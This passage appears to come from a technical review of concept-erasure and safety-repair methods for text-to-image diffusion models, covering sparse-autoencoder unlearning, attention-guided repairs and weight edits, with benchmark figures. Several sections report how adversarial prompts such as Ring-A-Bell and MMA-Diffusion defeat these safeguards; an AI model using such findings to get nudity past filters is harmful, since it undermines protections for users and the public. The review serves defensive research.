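Training sets W_enc, W_dec and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. TopK keeps the largest k entries and sets the others to zero. In SAeUron, x has 1,280 entries and z has 20,480, of which 32 are active.

To find the features for a concept, SAeUron compares each feature's share of the total activation in pictures with the concept and pictures without it. A feature that accounts for 5% of the activation in pictures of cats and 0.1% in other pictures gets a score of 0.049 for "cat". Very few features score highly. On average, SAeUron uses about two per object and one per style.

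While the model generates a picture, SAeUron changes each chosen feature wherever it is more active than usual:

z_i becomes γ · μ_i · z_i

Here μ_i is the feature's average activation in pictures with the concept, and γ is a negative number between −1 and −30. With γ = −10, a feature with an activation of 2 and an average of 0.5 gets a new value of −10. SAeUron therefore pushes the activations away from the concept, whereas setting the feature to zero would only remove it.

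Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. Its main scores are how often a classifier no longer recognises the erased concept in the generated pictures, and how often it still recognises other concepts. When erasing styles, SAeUron removed the target in 96.8% of pictures and preserved other styles in 98.7% and objects in 98.1%. The average of these three scores, 97.9%, was the best of the ten methods compared. SAeUron did worse on objects, averaging 83.7%, while SalUn, which retrains selected weights, averaged 94.3%.

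The autoencoder's training data also has to include the concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on half of the styles, SAeUron erased 99.8% of those but only 51% of the others. An operator who discovers a new kind of harmful picture might therefore have to train a new autoencoder.

Later work tries to match features to concepts more closely. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate feature to respond to each concept, using the words of the prompts as labels. This raised the average score for objects 9.2 percentage points above SAeUron's. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead lets a concept use several features, but trains the autoencoder to give different concepts clearly different patterns of features.

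### Good detectors, poor controls

A classifier also fails to recognise a cat in a picture that is mostly a grey blob, so UnlearnCanvas can count a ruined picture as a success. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens often. A vision-language model flagged serious visual flaws in 57% of the pictures from SAeUron, compared with 2% when nothing was erased. Human annotators were stricter than the model, and in a sample of 150 images a majority of them found flaws in 91% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the model had flagged 40%.

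The large negative values seem to be responsible. At typical settings, 28% of the values in SAeUron's altered activations fell outside the image model's normal range. The later layers then process inputs unlike those they were trained on.

The features themselves located objects well, so Cassano and colleagues kept them for detection only. Their method, patch embedding replacement, marks the positions where a concept's features are active, plus a margin of one cell. It then overwrites the activations there with activations from random unmarked positions in the same picture. These are the results for erasing objects, in percent:

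| Method | Target erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Flawed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron, with replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, with replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |

Replacement erased slightly fewer targets but produced much better pictures. Without the margin, SAeUron's rate of erased targets fell from 85% to 49%, so traces of an object evidently extend beyond the cells where its features are active. The marked cells were more scattered at the earliest steps, much like early attention maps.

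Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron effectively removes nudity from pictures made with I2P prompts. Cassano and colleagues counted exposed body parts, including bellies, feet and armpits, in 4,703 such pictures. The count was 743 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 18 with SAeUron and 47 with SAEmnesia. However, 98% of SAEmnesia's pictures were visibly flawed, so some of the drop may be due to the detector failing to find bodies in damaged images. With replacement, SAEmnesia's count fell to 27 and the share of flawed pictures to 40%.

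Adversarial prompts weakened all versions. An attack that adds five optimised tokens to the prompt reduced SAeUron's rate of erased objects from 84% to 34%. Replacement did not help, as the rate fell from 85% to 28%. Cywiński and Deja argue that such figures exaggerate the danger. In their own test, the object usually remained absent, and the classifier was choosing almost at random among the other labels. The CLIP similarity to the object's name barely rose, from 0.233 to 0.240. But if the classifier chooses at random when no object is present, the scores without an attack are less reliable too.

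The method did even worse when transferred to another model. With an autoencoder for SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, the classifier still recognised the object meant to be erased in about 86% of pictures, whether the method steered the features or replaced the marked cells.

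## Repairing generations while sampling runs

Zeroing a concept's components changes the model for every prompt, including harmless ones. A repair during sampling can instead change only the part of the forming image that is becoming unsafe, and the user still gets an image rather than a refusal. Several of these methods use attention to find the unsafe part, so their results test in practice whether attention maps show where to intervene.

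### Steering the whole image

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, extended classifier-free guidance with a third noise prediction. It comes from a fixed text u that lists unwanted content such as nudity, blood and weapons, and the sampler steers away from it:

ε̃ = ε(z) + γ · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − μ · (ε(z, u) − ε(z))]

Each number in the grid has its own factor μ, which is 0 where ε(z, c) exceeds ε(z, u) by at least a set threshold, and at most 1 elsewhere. Suppose the predictions for one number are 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.28 with the unsafe text. With γ = 7, ordinary guidance gives 0.90, while guidance with μ = 1 gives 0.20 + 7 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.34.

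On the I2P prompts, the weakest of four settings reduced the share of images that automatic classifiers judged inappropriate from 39% to 29%, and the strongest reduced it to 9%. The classifiers wrongly flag roughly 9% of images, so little unsafe content may have remained at the strongest setting. But that setting often produces a very different picture.

The choice of setting matters even more for adversarial prompts. When *Detect-and-Guide* tested Safe Latent Diffusion on prompts from MMA-Diffusion, the medium setting removed only 1.5% of the detected nudity and the strong setting removed 48%. A paper that reports outperforming Safe Latent Diffusion may therefore have tested only one of its weaker settings.

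### Guiding only the marked region

*Detect-and-Guide* keeps this kind of guidance but confines it to a region marked by an attention map. The untuned map is too imprecise for this, so the researchers tune a set of token vectors:

1. They generate five unsafe and three safe images. A segmentation tool outlines the exposed skin, and the safe images get an empty outline.
2. They start with the vectors for "nude person" and adjust them until their cross-attention maps match the outlines across the denoising steps.
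3. During a new generation, they compare the model's image queries with the keys of the tuned vectors. This gives a map Â with values from 0 to 1, and the tuned vectors themselves add nothing to the picture.
4. After five warm-up steps, safety guidance acts wherever Â is at least 0.01.

The tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the map and the outline. A map value of 0.9 gives a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.11 at a pixel inside the outline but −log 0.1 = 2.30 at a pixel outside it, which discourages spread into the background.

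The guidance is stronger for large objects and confident detections:

strength = 5 · (share of the grid the object covers) · T

The method treats each connected region where Â is at least 0.5 as an object. T rises from 1 to 5 as Â increases. When T is 5, an object covering 20% of the grid gets a strength of 5 × 0.2 × 5 = 5, and one covering 4% gets a strength of 1. If more than 80% of the grid passes the lower threshold of 0.01, the method applies no guidance, because the picture probably has no distinct objects yet.

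The main test used 931 sexual prompts from I2P, with four images each, and NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. To measure side effects, the researchers generated pictures from 1,000 COCO captions. FID compares two sets of pictures, and a lower value means they are more alike. The last column shows how well a vision-language model thought the pictures matched the captions, from 0 to 1:

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Exposed body parts detected | FID from the original model's pictures | Match with captions |
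|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1,070 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 660 | 31.7 | 0.70 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 207 | 41.1 | 0.64 |
| SEGA, a related guidance method | 155 | 33.5 | 0.70 |
| Detect-and-Guide | 86 | 23.7 | 0.72 |

Male chests account for 32 of the 86 remaining detections. SalUn, which retrains weights, removed every detection, but its caption score fell to 0.42. On adversarial prompts, Detect-and-Guide removed 88% of detections for Ring-A-Bell and 78% for MMA-Diffusion, while the best retrained models removed over 99%.

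The researchers also applied the same two kinds of guidance with and without the map:

| Guidance | Detections removed, no map | Detections removed, with map | FID, no map | FID, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 81% | 98% | 41.1 | 28.0 |
| SEGA | 86% | 92% | 33.5 | 23.7 |

The map seems to improve both safety and preservation, but the versions with a map also adjust the guidance strength and use a different warm-up period. Strength alone has a large effect. In the SEGA version, dropping the factor T cut the share removed from 92% to 54%. Dropping the adjustment for area raised the share to 97%, but it also raised FID to 38.6, worse than SEGA without a map. So if the strength is wrong, confining the guidance to a region doesn't protect the rest of the picture.

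The repair failed on some unsafe pictures because the prompt triggered a memorised image, which largely determined the picture within the first few steps, before the guidance began. A detector that checks for copying at the first step could flag such runs in time to stop them.

### Replacing text content inside the region

*SafeCtrl* changes what the cross-attention layers add to the image rather than editing the noise predictions. Its detection block has a few trained tokens that represent unsafe concepts. The block combines their cross-attention map with the self-attention among image positions to get a risk map. It then smooths this map across sampling steps, weighting the current map by 0.7 and the previous smoothed map by 0.3.

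A second block processes the original prompt with its own trained key and value weights. The layer's new output is

Z_new = (1 − M) · Z + M · Z′

where M is the smoothed risk map, Z the ordinary output and Z′ the output of the second block. At a position where M is 0.8, 80% of the output comes from the second block. The researchers trained this block on pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe, so that it learned to favour the safe one. This training doesn't require outlines of unsafe regions, although the detection block needs about ten outlined images per concept.

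With Stable Diffusion 2.1, SafeCtrl reduced NudeNet detections on I2P from 586 to 55. Safe Latent Diffusion left 212, though that figure is only for its medium setting. SafeCtrl can also turn a gun into a toy or a ghost into a snowman.

The most informative control in this group of studies applied the same trained suppression to the whole image:

| Where SafeCtrl acts | NudeNet detections | FID | CLIP score |
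|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 48 | 20.7 | 30.5 |
| Marked region | 55 | 12.1 | 31.5 |

The map made the repair slightly less thorough but preserved the pictures much better. The suppression can remove unsafe content without information about where it is.

SafeCtrl acts mainly late in the run, when its risk map is more accurate. *Detect-and-Guide* begins much earlier, and found that a map from a single step can be enough. Its tuning included examples from every noise level, which may explain part of the difference.

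### Changing the attention weights

A more direct repair lowers attention itself. *Mitigating inappropriate concepts in text-to-image generation with attention-guided Image editing* tests this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two maps, one for the prompt and one for a list of unsafe category names. Wherever the unsafe map is higher, the method subtracts part of the difference:

M = M_prompt − λ · max(0, M_unsafe − M_prompt)

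With values of 0.4 and 0.6 at one position and λ = 0.3, the prompt's attention falls to 0.34. This setting reduced the share of I2P images that classifiers judged inappropriate only from 36% to 33%, compared with 9% for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Raising λ to 0.9 increased the share to 54%, because the images became so distorted that the classifiers flagged them.

Crowd workers judged the method more favourably than the classifiers did. They ranked the results of four repairs for each of 100 original pictures, and this method came first for removing inappropriate elements, with an average rank of 2.00 compared with 2.61 for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. The classifiers may have missed small but useful changes. The workers also saw the original picture beside the repaired ones, so they may have favoured the version that looked most like it.

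Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, use a classifier to decide which attention weights to change. They tested the method on FLUX.1 [dev] with an adapter (a small set of added weights) that makes the model produce explicit images.

Before generation, they train a sparse logistic classifier on attention maps from labelled examples. For each layer and head, it learns a set of weights W:

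W = argmin Σ_i BCE(y_i, σ(⟨W, a_i⟩)) + β‖W‖₁

a_i is the attention map of example i, and y_i is 1 if the example is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The function σ turns the score ⟨W, a_i⟩ into a probability, and BCE penalises the gap between that probability and y_i. The last term pushes most entries of W to zero, so the classifier relies on relatively few attention weights.

Each denoising step then has three parts:

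1. The model runs once, and the method records its attention maps, Φ.
2. The method searches for new maps, φ, with a lower loss.
3. The model runs again with φ in place of its own maps, and the sampler uses this second prediction.

The loss has three terms, each summed over layers and heads:

L(φ) = Σ‖φ − Φ_safe‖² + λ · Σ⟨φ, W⟩ + (1/η) · Σ KL(φ ‖ Φ)

The first term keeps the new maps close to safe reference maps from the "base model", presumably FLUX without the adapter. The second lowers the attention that the classifier associates with unsafe images. The third uses KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to limit how far the new maps can move from the recorded ones.

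The search takes five gradient steps of size 0.1, starting from Φ. It leaves out the gradient of the third term and relies on the small steps to keep φ close to Φ. Suppose an attention weight is 0.40, its safe reference is 0.10 and its entry in W is 1. With λ = 1.5, the gradient is 2 × 0.30 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.1, so one step lowers the weight to 0.19.

After each step, a softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1 again. If the code did exactly this, the maps would flatten even without a safety correction. A row of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would become 0.45, 0.29 and 0.25 after one softmax, and nearly even after five. The working code presumably updates the scores before the softmax instead.

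The table shows the share of images flagged by NudeNet and by Qwen-VL, a vision-language model. MCE, which edits the model to erase concepts, had the lowest NudeNet rates among the methods they compared with their own:

| Detector and prompts | No repair | MCE | Introspective Attention Modulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, I2P | 56.3% | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| NudeNet, reworded prompts | 81.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
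| Qwen-VL, I2P | 8.1% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-VL, reworded prompts | 60.0% | 57.0% | 48.0% |

A lot of nudity remains after the repair. On the reworded prompts, NudeNet still flagged seven images in ten and Qwen-VL nearly half. The best result, the drop from 8.1% to 1.7% (75 images to 16), comes from a judge that flagged few of the unrepaired images. The repaired images matched their prompts as well as before, with a CLIP score on I2P of 30.8, compared with 30.5 without the repair.

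The strength of the correction is unclear. Azam and colleagues define a ratio:

r = 1 − ‖φ − Φ_safe‖ / ‖Φ − Φ_safe‖

A larger ratio r means a stronger correction. Reducing the distance to the safe reference from 10 to 7.5 gives r = 0.25, and reducing it from 10 to 5 gives r = 0.5. Yet the paper labels 0.25 "strong" and 0.5 "light" in its results, with NudeNet rates on I2P of 39.6% and 53.3%, respectively. Its description of the experiment also pairs 0.25 with the lowest safety weight, λ = 0.5, although the default is 1.5. Anyone reproducing the best result would have to find out which setting produced it.

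The loss also makes it hard to tell how much the classifier contributes. If the safe reference comes from FLUX without the adapter, the first term alone would undo part of the adapter's effect, even with no information about which attention is unsafe. A run with λ = 0 would measure how much the first term does alone, but the reported values are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

### Marking patches in joint attention

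*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* introduces the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), which also covers image editing. When FLUX.1 generates a picture from text, the image positions attend strongly to the prompt for about three steps and then mostly to each other. When FLUX.1 Kontext edits a picture, the image positions attend strongly to the reference picture for most of the run. UVR therefore intervenes mainly in the early steps during generation from text, but continues to intervene in later steps during editing.

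To locate unsafe content, UVR uses attention outputs instead of weights, much as *ConceptAttention* does. The researchers generate two unsafe images and store the outputs of 29 patches that show nudity, taken from one middle block at the last step. These stored vectors are called anchors. In a new run, the score of each patch is

score = mean over anchors o of (O · o) / √D

where O is the patch's attention output and D its number of entries. UVR marks patches whose score reaches a threshold, then keeps the main connected regions. For editing, it also adds a margin around them.

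In text-to-image generation, UVR overwrites the marked patches during the early steps:

O_new = 0.001 · O + 0.999 · noise

The later steps process this noise like any other and fill the gap. For editing, UVR instead multiplies the marked patches' attention scores for the prompt and the reference picture by 0.2, or by 0.4 in the margin. It also slightly raises the marked patches' scores for unmarked patches.

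These are the numbers of images in which NudeNet found nudity:

| Task | No repair | Safe Latent Diffusion | ESD | UVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, 854 I2P prompts | 207 | 46 | 48 | 40 |
| Generation, 1,039 adversarial prompts | 449 | 220 | 193 | 97 |
| Editing unsafe pictures from I2P prompts | 175 | 69 | 94 | 46 |
| Editing unsafe pictures from adversarial prompts | 402 | 319 | 397 | 151 |

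UVR's advantage is small on ordinary I2P prompts but large on adversarial ones, where it left fewer than half as many unsafe images as Safe Latent Diffusion. Unsafe edits are harder to repair, and more than a third of those in the last row remained unsafe.

In generation, nearly all of UVR's reduction in unsafe images comes from the noise. On the adversarial prompts, 43.2% of images were unsafe without a repair, 9.3% with UVR, and 39.4% with UVR when the noise was left out. UVR's success at this task is therefore evidence that attention outputs can locate nudity early, but not that lowering attention removes it. In editing, lowering attention mattered more.

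The locator also falsely detected nudity in 6% of cases and a weapon in 18% on harmless COCO captions. A false alarm does less harm here than in a filter, because the user still gets a picture, and the average CLIP score on harmless captions hardly changed. But UVR cannot judge context, and the researchers recommend human oversight for uses such as medical or journalistic images.

### What a successful repair shows about the map

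The map in *Detect-and-Guide* only selects a region, and the guidance changes what appears there. A successful repair therefore shows that the map is useful for locating the region to change, but it doesn't show that the map faithfully explains the model's behavior.

Three controls would test the locators more directly:

- **A random mask of the same size.** If it removed as much nudity as the map does, the location would not matter.
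- **A map for another concept, such as "hair".** If this worked equally well, the unsafe map might only be finding people.
- **An external segmenter.** It could outline the nudity in the unrepaired picture, and the researchers could then repair that region in a second run with the same seed. The difference in results would show how much accuracy the attention-based locator costs.

*Detect-and-Guide*, *SafeCtrl*, Introspective Attention Modulation and UVR report none of these controls. *Detect-and-Guide* and UVR do use a segmenter, but only to prepare their examples. UVR also compares its locator with one based on attention to text tokens. UVR's locator was more accurate for nudity (98% compared with 93%) but no better for weapons in generated images. UVR does not compare the repairs that the two locators would produce.

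SafeCtrl's whole-image control, the best available evidence, suggests that a map helps keep the rest of the picture intact but is not needed to remove the unsafe content.

Results from methods without maps support this. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a decision rule to existing repairs. In the version for Safe Latent Diffusion, it compares the noise predictions at each step and estimates how much a proposed correction g overlaps with the direction h that preserves the prompt:

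overlap = max(0, cosine similarity(g, h))

If the overlap is too large, the method chooses a gentler correction or adds none. These are the shares of adversarial prompts that still produced nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Prompts | Safe Latent Diffusion | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 48.1% | 8.9% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 88.1% | 16.9% |

Image quality on harmless captions also improved. FID fell from 36.5 to 32.7, although it was 25.0 without any repair. These gains came from better decisions about when and how strongly to intervene, without using an attention map.

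Other methods also work without a mask. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adjusts the prompt's vectors during sampling, using the intermediate images to find a safer direction. *DTVI* (2026) weakens the part of each cross-attention layer's features that points in an unsafe direction. It estimates that direction from safe and unsafe prompts.

### Cost and access

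In the UVR paper's tests on FLUX.1 [dev] with 28 steps, an image took 19 seconds without a repair method, 21 seconds with UVR if it found nothing unsafe, and 25 seconds if it intervened. Safe Latent Diffusion took 31 seconds. If UVR intervened in 1% of requests, the average would be about 21.04 seconds, or 11% longer than without UVR. Most of the added time would come from checking harmless images.

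On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method that subtracts attention maps took 5.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 without repair and 7.8 for Safe Latent Diffusion. *Detect-and-Guide* needs three noise predictions per step instead of the usual two, so it requires about 50% more network computation.

Azam and colleagues report no running times. Their method runs the network twice per step, so a 28-step run takes at least 56 passes, and the search for new maps adds further computation. A 1024 × 1024 pixel image has 4,096 image tokens. With 512 text tokens, each head's attention matrix has about 21 million entries in every block. Fast attention software normally avoids storing this matrix, but a method that edits the attention weights has to work with them directly.

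All these repairs need access to the network while it runs, so a company that hosts the model can add them but a customer who only sends prompts cannot. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the repair out, as they can with the usual filters.

Azam and colleagues set out to protect against unsafe adapters, but a person who installs one at home has no reason to switch on the repair. The repair makes more sense for a website that runs adapters uploaded by its users, although the website could also screen the adapters and refuse the unsafe ones.

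## Removing concepts by editing weights

Unlike a filter or a repair during sampling, concept erasure changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the protection. A developer could instead train a new model without the unwanted pictures, but this is expensive and may not work well. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took about 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts from the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

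### Training a model to steer away

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), turns negative guidance into a training target. A negative prompt steers one run away from a concept, whereas ESD trains the model to steer away by itself whenever it receives the concept's name. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original network, ε*, and trains a second copy, ε_θ, to match

ε_θ(x_t, c) ← ε*(x_t) − η · [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t)]

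The bracket is the change in the noise prediction caused by adding the concept's name, c. ESD subtracts η times this change from the prediction made without the name. If the original network predicts 0.30 with the name and 0.20 without it, the target for η = 1 is 0.10. Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the reversal. If w = 6 and the edited network still predicts 0.20 without a prompt, the sampler uses 7 × 0.10 − 6 × 0.20 = −0.50, whereas with the original network it would have used 0.90.

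ESD needs no training images. The copy being trained generates partly denoised latents from the concept's name, and the frozen copy supplies the two predictions. Training takes 1,000 updates.

The result depends on which weights ESD trains. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, but the self-attention layers contributed in both cases. They therefore recommend training only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) to erase a named painter's style, and the other layers (ESD-u) to erase nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style also removed parts of that style from pictures in other painters' styles.

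A larger η erases more but eventually damages the pictures. Chen, Wang and Li (2025), in *Bi-Erasing*, found that attacks on ESD succeeded less often as η rose, while FID worsened sharply above η = 1. When they added a second target that pulls the model towards safe pictures, FID improved from 15.87 to 15.48, but the share of successful attacks rose from 48% to 57%. *Obliviate* (2026) applies negative guidance to autoregressive image models and finds a similar trade-off, steeper in some models than in others.

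### Shrinking the concept's attention map

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, train the model to stop attending to the concept's name. Their method needs a few pictures of the concept, for example of Elon Musk. At each update it adds noise to one of them, runs the U-Net with a prompt that names Musk, and collects the maps of the name's tokens from every cross-attention layer. The loss is the sum of the squared weights in these maps:

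L = Σ ‖a‖²

A cell with an attention weight of 0.67 adds 0.45 to the loss, while one with a weight of 0.09 adds less than 0.01, so training mostly lowers the strongest attention. Training can take as few as 35 updates, or about 30 seconds.

The softmax then gives the lost attention to other tokens, including any neighbouring word that has absorbed some of the concept's meaning.

Zhang and colleagues define forgetting a concept as separating its prompts from its visual content, so a model that has forgotten Musk in this sense may still be able to generate images of him.

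### Rewriting the key and value matrices

The most influential of the early methods involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, start from the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a token's text vector into a key and a value. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces each old matrix, W_old, with a new one, W, that minimises

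Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

E is the list of concepts to erase and P the list to preserve. The first sum pushes the output for each erased concept, c_i, towards a chosen replacement, v_i*. The second keeps the output for each preserved concept, c_j, as it was. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the solution directly:

W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

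To remove a painter, the edit substitutes the model's original output for a different concept, such as "art", and to remove nudity, it substitutes the original output for an empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute and changes both how much attention a word receives and what content it adds.

A two-dimensional example shows how it works. The old matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The erased concept is (1, 0), and for simplicity its replacement is zero. The preserved concept is (0.6, 0.8).

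1. The erased concept adds nothing to the first bracket because its replacement is zero. The preserved concept gives a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).
2. In the second bracket, the erased concept adds 1 to the top left entry. The rows are (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).
3. The inverse of that matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125).
4. Multiplying the first bracket by the inverse gives the new matrix, with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

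| Concept | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Preserved | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| On neither list | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.6) |

### Why neighbouring concepts suffer

The edit meets both of its goals exactly, yet it changes a concept that nobody asked it to change. The unlisted concept is a mixture of the other two:

(0.8, 0.6) = 0.35 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8)

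Multiplying a mixture by a matrix gives the sum of the results for each part, so the edit removes the first part and keeps the second. The result, (0.45, 0.6), has the same direction as the preserved concept but is shorter. If the erased concept were Van Gogh and the preserved one Monet, the name of an unlisted painter who resembles both would now act like a weak "Monet". Researchers call such side effects collateral damage.

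Adding the third painter to the preserved list doesn't solve the problem in two dimensions, because no matrix can meet all three requirements. Real text vectors have hundreds of entries, so a matrix can meet more requirements at once, but long lists can still exceed that limit. When UCE erased 100 of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 artists erased, it fell to 21.1 and FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4. Later methods can handle more edits, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one, EMCID, that scales to more than 1,000.

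Many versions of UCE add a penalty for changing the matrix, which makes the edit gentler and ensures that the inverse exists. If this penalty and the preservation term both have a weight of 1, the unlisted concept in the example becomes (0.52, 0.6), slightly closer to its old output. But the erased concept becomes (0.55, 0), so more than half of it remains, and even the preserved concept shifts to (0.44, 0.8).

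Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to remove only what makes the target distinctive. Their method, CARE, leaves the weights alone and changes the value vectors in cross-attention during sampling. An earlier method, AdaVD, subtracts the part of each value vector that points along the target's own value vector, t. CARE subtracts along a different direction:

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

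The rows of B are the value vectors of M concepts to keep. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the kept concepts share, and a smaller γ protects those concepts more strongly. A gate limits the change to vectors that resemble the target. With the gate fully open, one kept concept and γ = 0.2, the earlier vectors change as follows:

| Concept | Subtracting along t | Subtracting along d |
|---|---|---|
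| Target (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Kept (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.49, 0.86) |

Removing CARE's direction barely changes the kept concept, but it leaves the target with half its length. What remains of the target points almost exactly towards the kept concept. For two celebrities, this could mean that the erased name still produces a face, but not that celebrity's.

After erasing Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Upman and colleagues used FID to measure how much pictures of Tom Cruise had changed, with lower scores meaning less change. FID was 5.9 with CARE, 13.1 with AdaVD and 71.2 with MACE, which trains a small adapter for each erased concept and merges the adapters into the weights. CARE also removed Lee slightly better than AdaVD did. When Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were erased together, however, Mickey remained more recognisable with CARE than with AdaVD. Erasure also weakened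 when the kept concepts were too similar to the target.

CARE relies entirely on cross-attention, and its protection does not come with the weights.

### Scaling the matrix edit

UCE works less well on larger models. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, attribute this to the number of key and value weights in cross-attention, which grows from 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 340 million in SDXL. UCE tends to spread many tiny changes over all of them. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's objective:

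λ · Σ |w|

where the sum covers every weight in the matrix. This penalty has no one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It moves the matrix a little towards UCE's goal, then shrinks every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. At the end, 80 to 90% of the cross-attention weights are zero. The whole edit takes less than two minutes.

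On SDXL, the number of I2P images with nudity was 61 without an edit, 37 with UCE and 16 with SPACE. Novello and Tonello also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5. These are the percentages of images with nudity:

| Method | I2P nudity prompts | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.9 | 98.2 | 71.6 |
| UCE | 39.4 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| SPACE, medium | 21.1 | 27.7 | 14.1 |
| SPACE, strong | 2.8 | 24.5 | 6.3 |

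Repeating the edit without the penalty did not erase Van Gogh's style effectively, so the zeros do seem to matter. But they also affect other styles. A CLIP-based classifier gave these results for SDXL, in percent, after an edit that was meant to erase only Van Gogh:

| Style recognised | No edit | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| Picasso | 100 | 98 | 58 |
| Andy Warhol | 98 | 96 | 74 |

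When used to remove Van Gogh, SPACE damaged Picasso more than Van Gogh. For this edit, it is hard to accept Novello and Tonello's description of the result as the best balance between erasure and preservation. Someone who wanted Van Gogh removed and Picasso kept would probably prefer UCE, which did little damage to either.

### Moving the edit to the text encoder

SPACE still depends on cross-attention, but many recent models no longer have separate cross-attention layers. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains that matrix edits of this type modify the linear projections inside cross-attention. In joint attention, a word's vector changes from layer to layer, so an edit that assumes one fixed vector does not match what the later layers receive.

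One way around this is to edit the text encoder, which every prompt passes through. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) builds on the causal tracing that pointed to CLIP's first block. Its first attempt pushed that block's output in random directions for nudity prompts. Nudity fell from 24.8% to 0.75% of images, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187. The early block handles basic features that many concepts share.

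Their final method, HiRM, still changes only the first block's weights but measures success at the last block:

L = (1/T) · Σ ‖h_t − c · r_t‖²

Here h_t is the encoder's final vector for token t of a prompt with the unwanted concept, T is the number of tokens, r_t is the new direction and c sets its strength. The direction can be random or meaningful. For a painter, it can come from a general term for pictures. For nudity, HiRM takes the prompt's own final vectors and subtracts an estimated nudity direction. The table compares this second version with older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again in percentages of images with nudity:

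| Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell, shortest prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.8 | 95.8 | 78.2 |
| ESD | 3.8 | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| UCE | 0.9 | 6.3 | 35.2 |
| HiRM | 0.7 | 1.1 | 19.0 |

UCE's rate on Ring-A-Bell is 6% here, 22% in the tests by Bae and colleagues and 65% in those by Novello and Tonello. The studies differ in the model version, the settings of the nudity detector and probably the words they chose to erase with UCE, so rates from different papers are weak evidence of which method is better.

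HiRM does not use cross-attention, so Lee and colleagues could put the edited CLIP encoder into FLUX.1 [dev] without further training. On the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 88% to 38%, and the CLIP score on captions did not change. FLUX also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM does not edit, and this may explain much of the remaining nudity.

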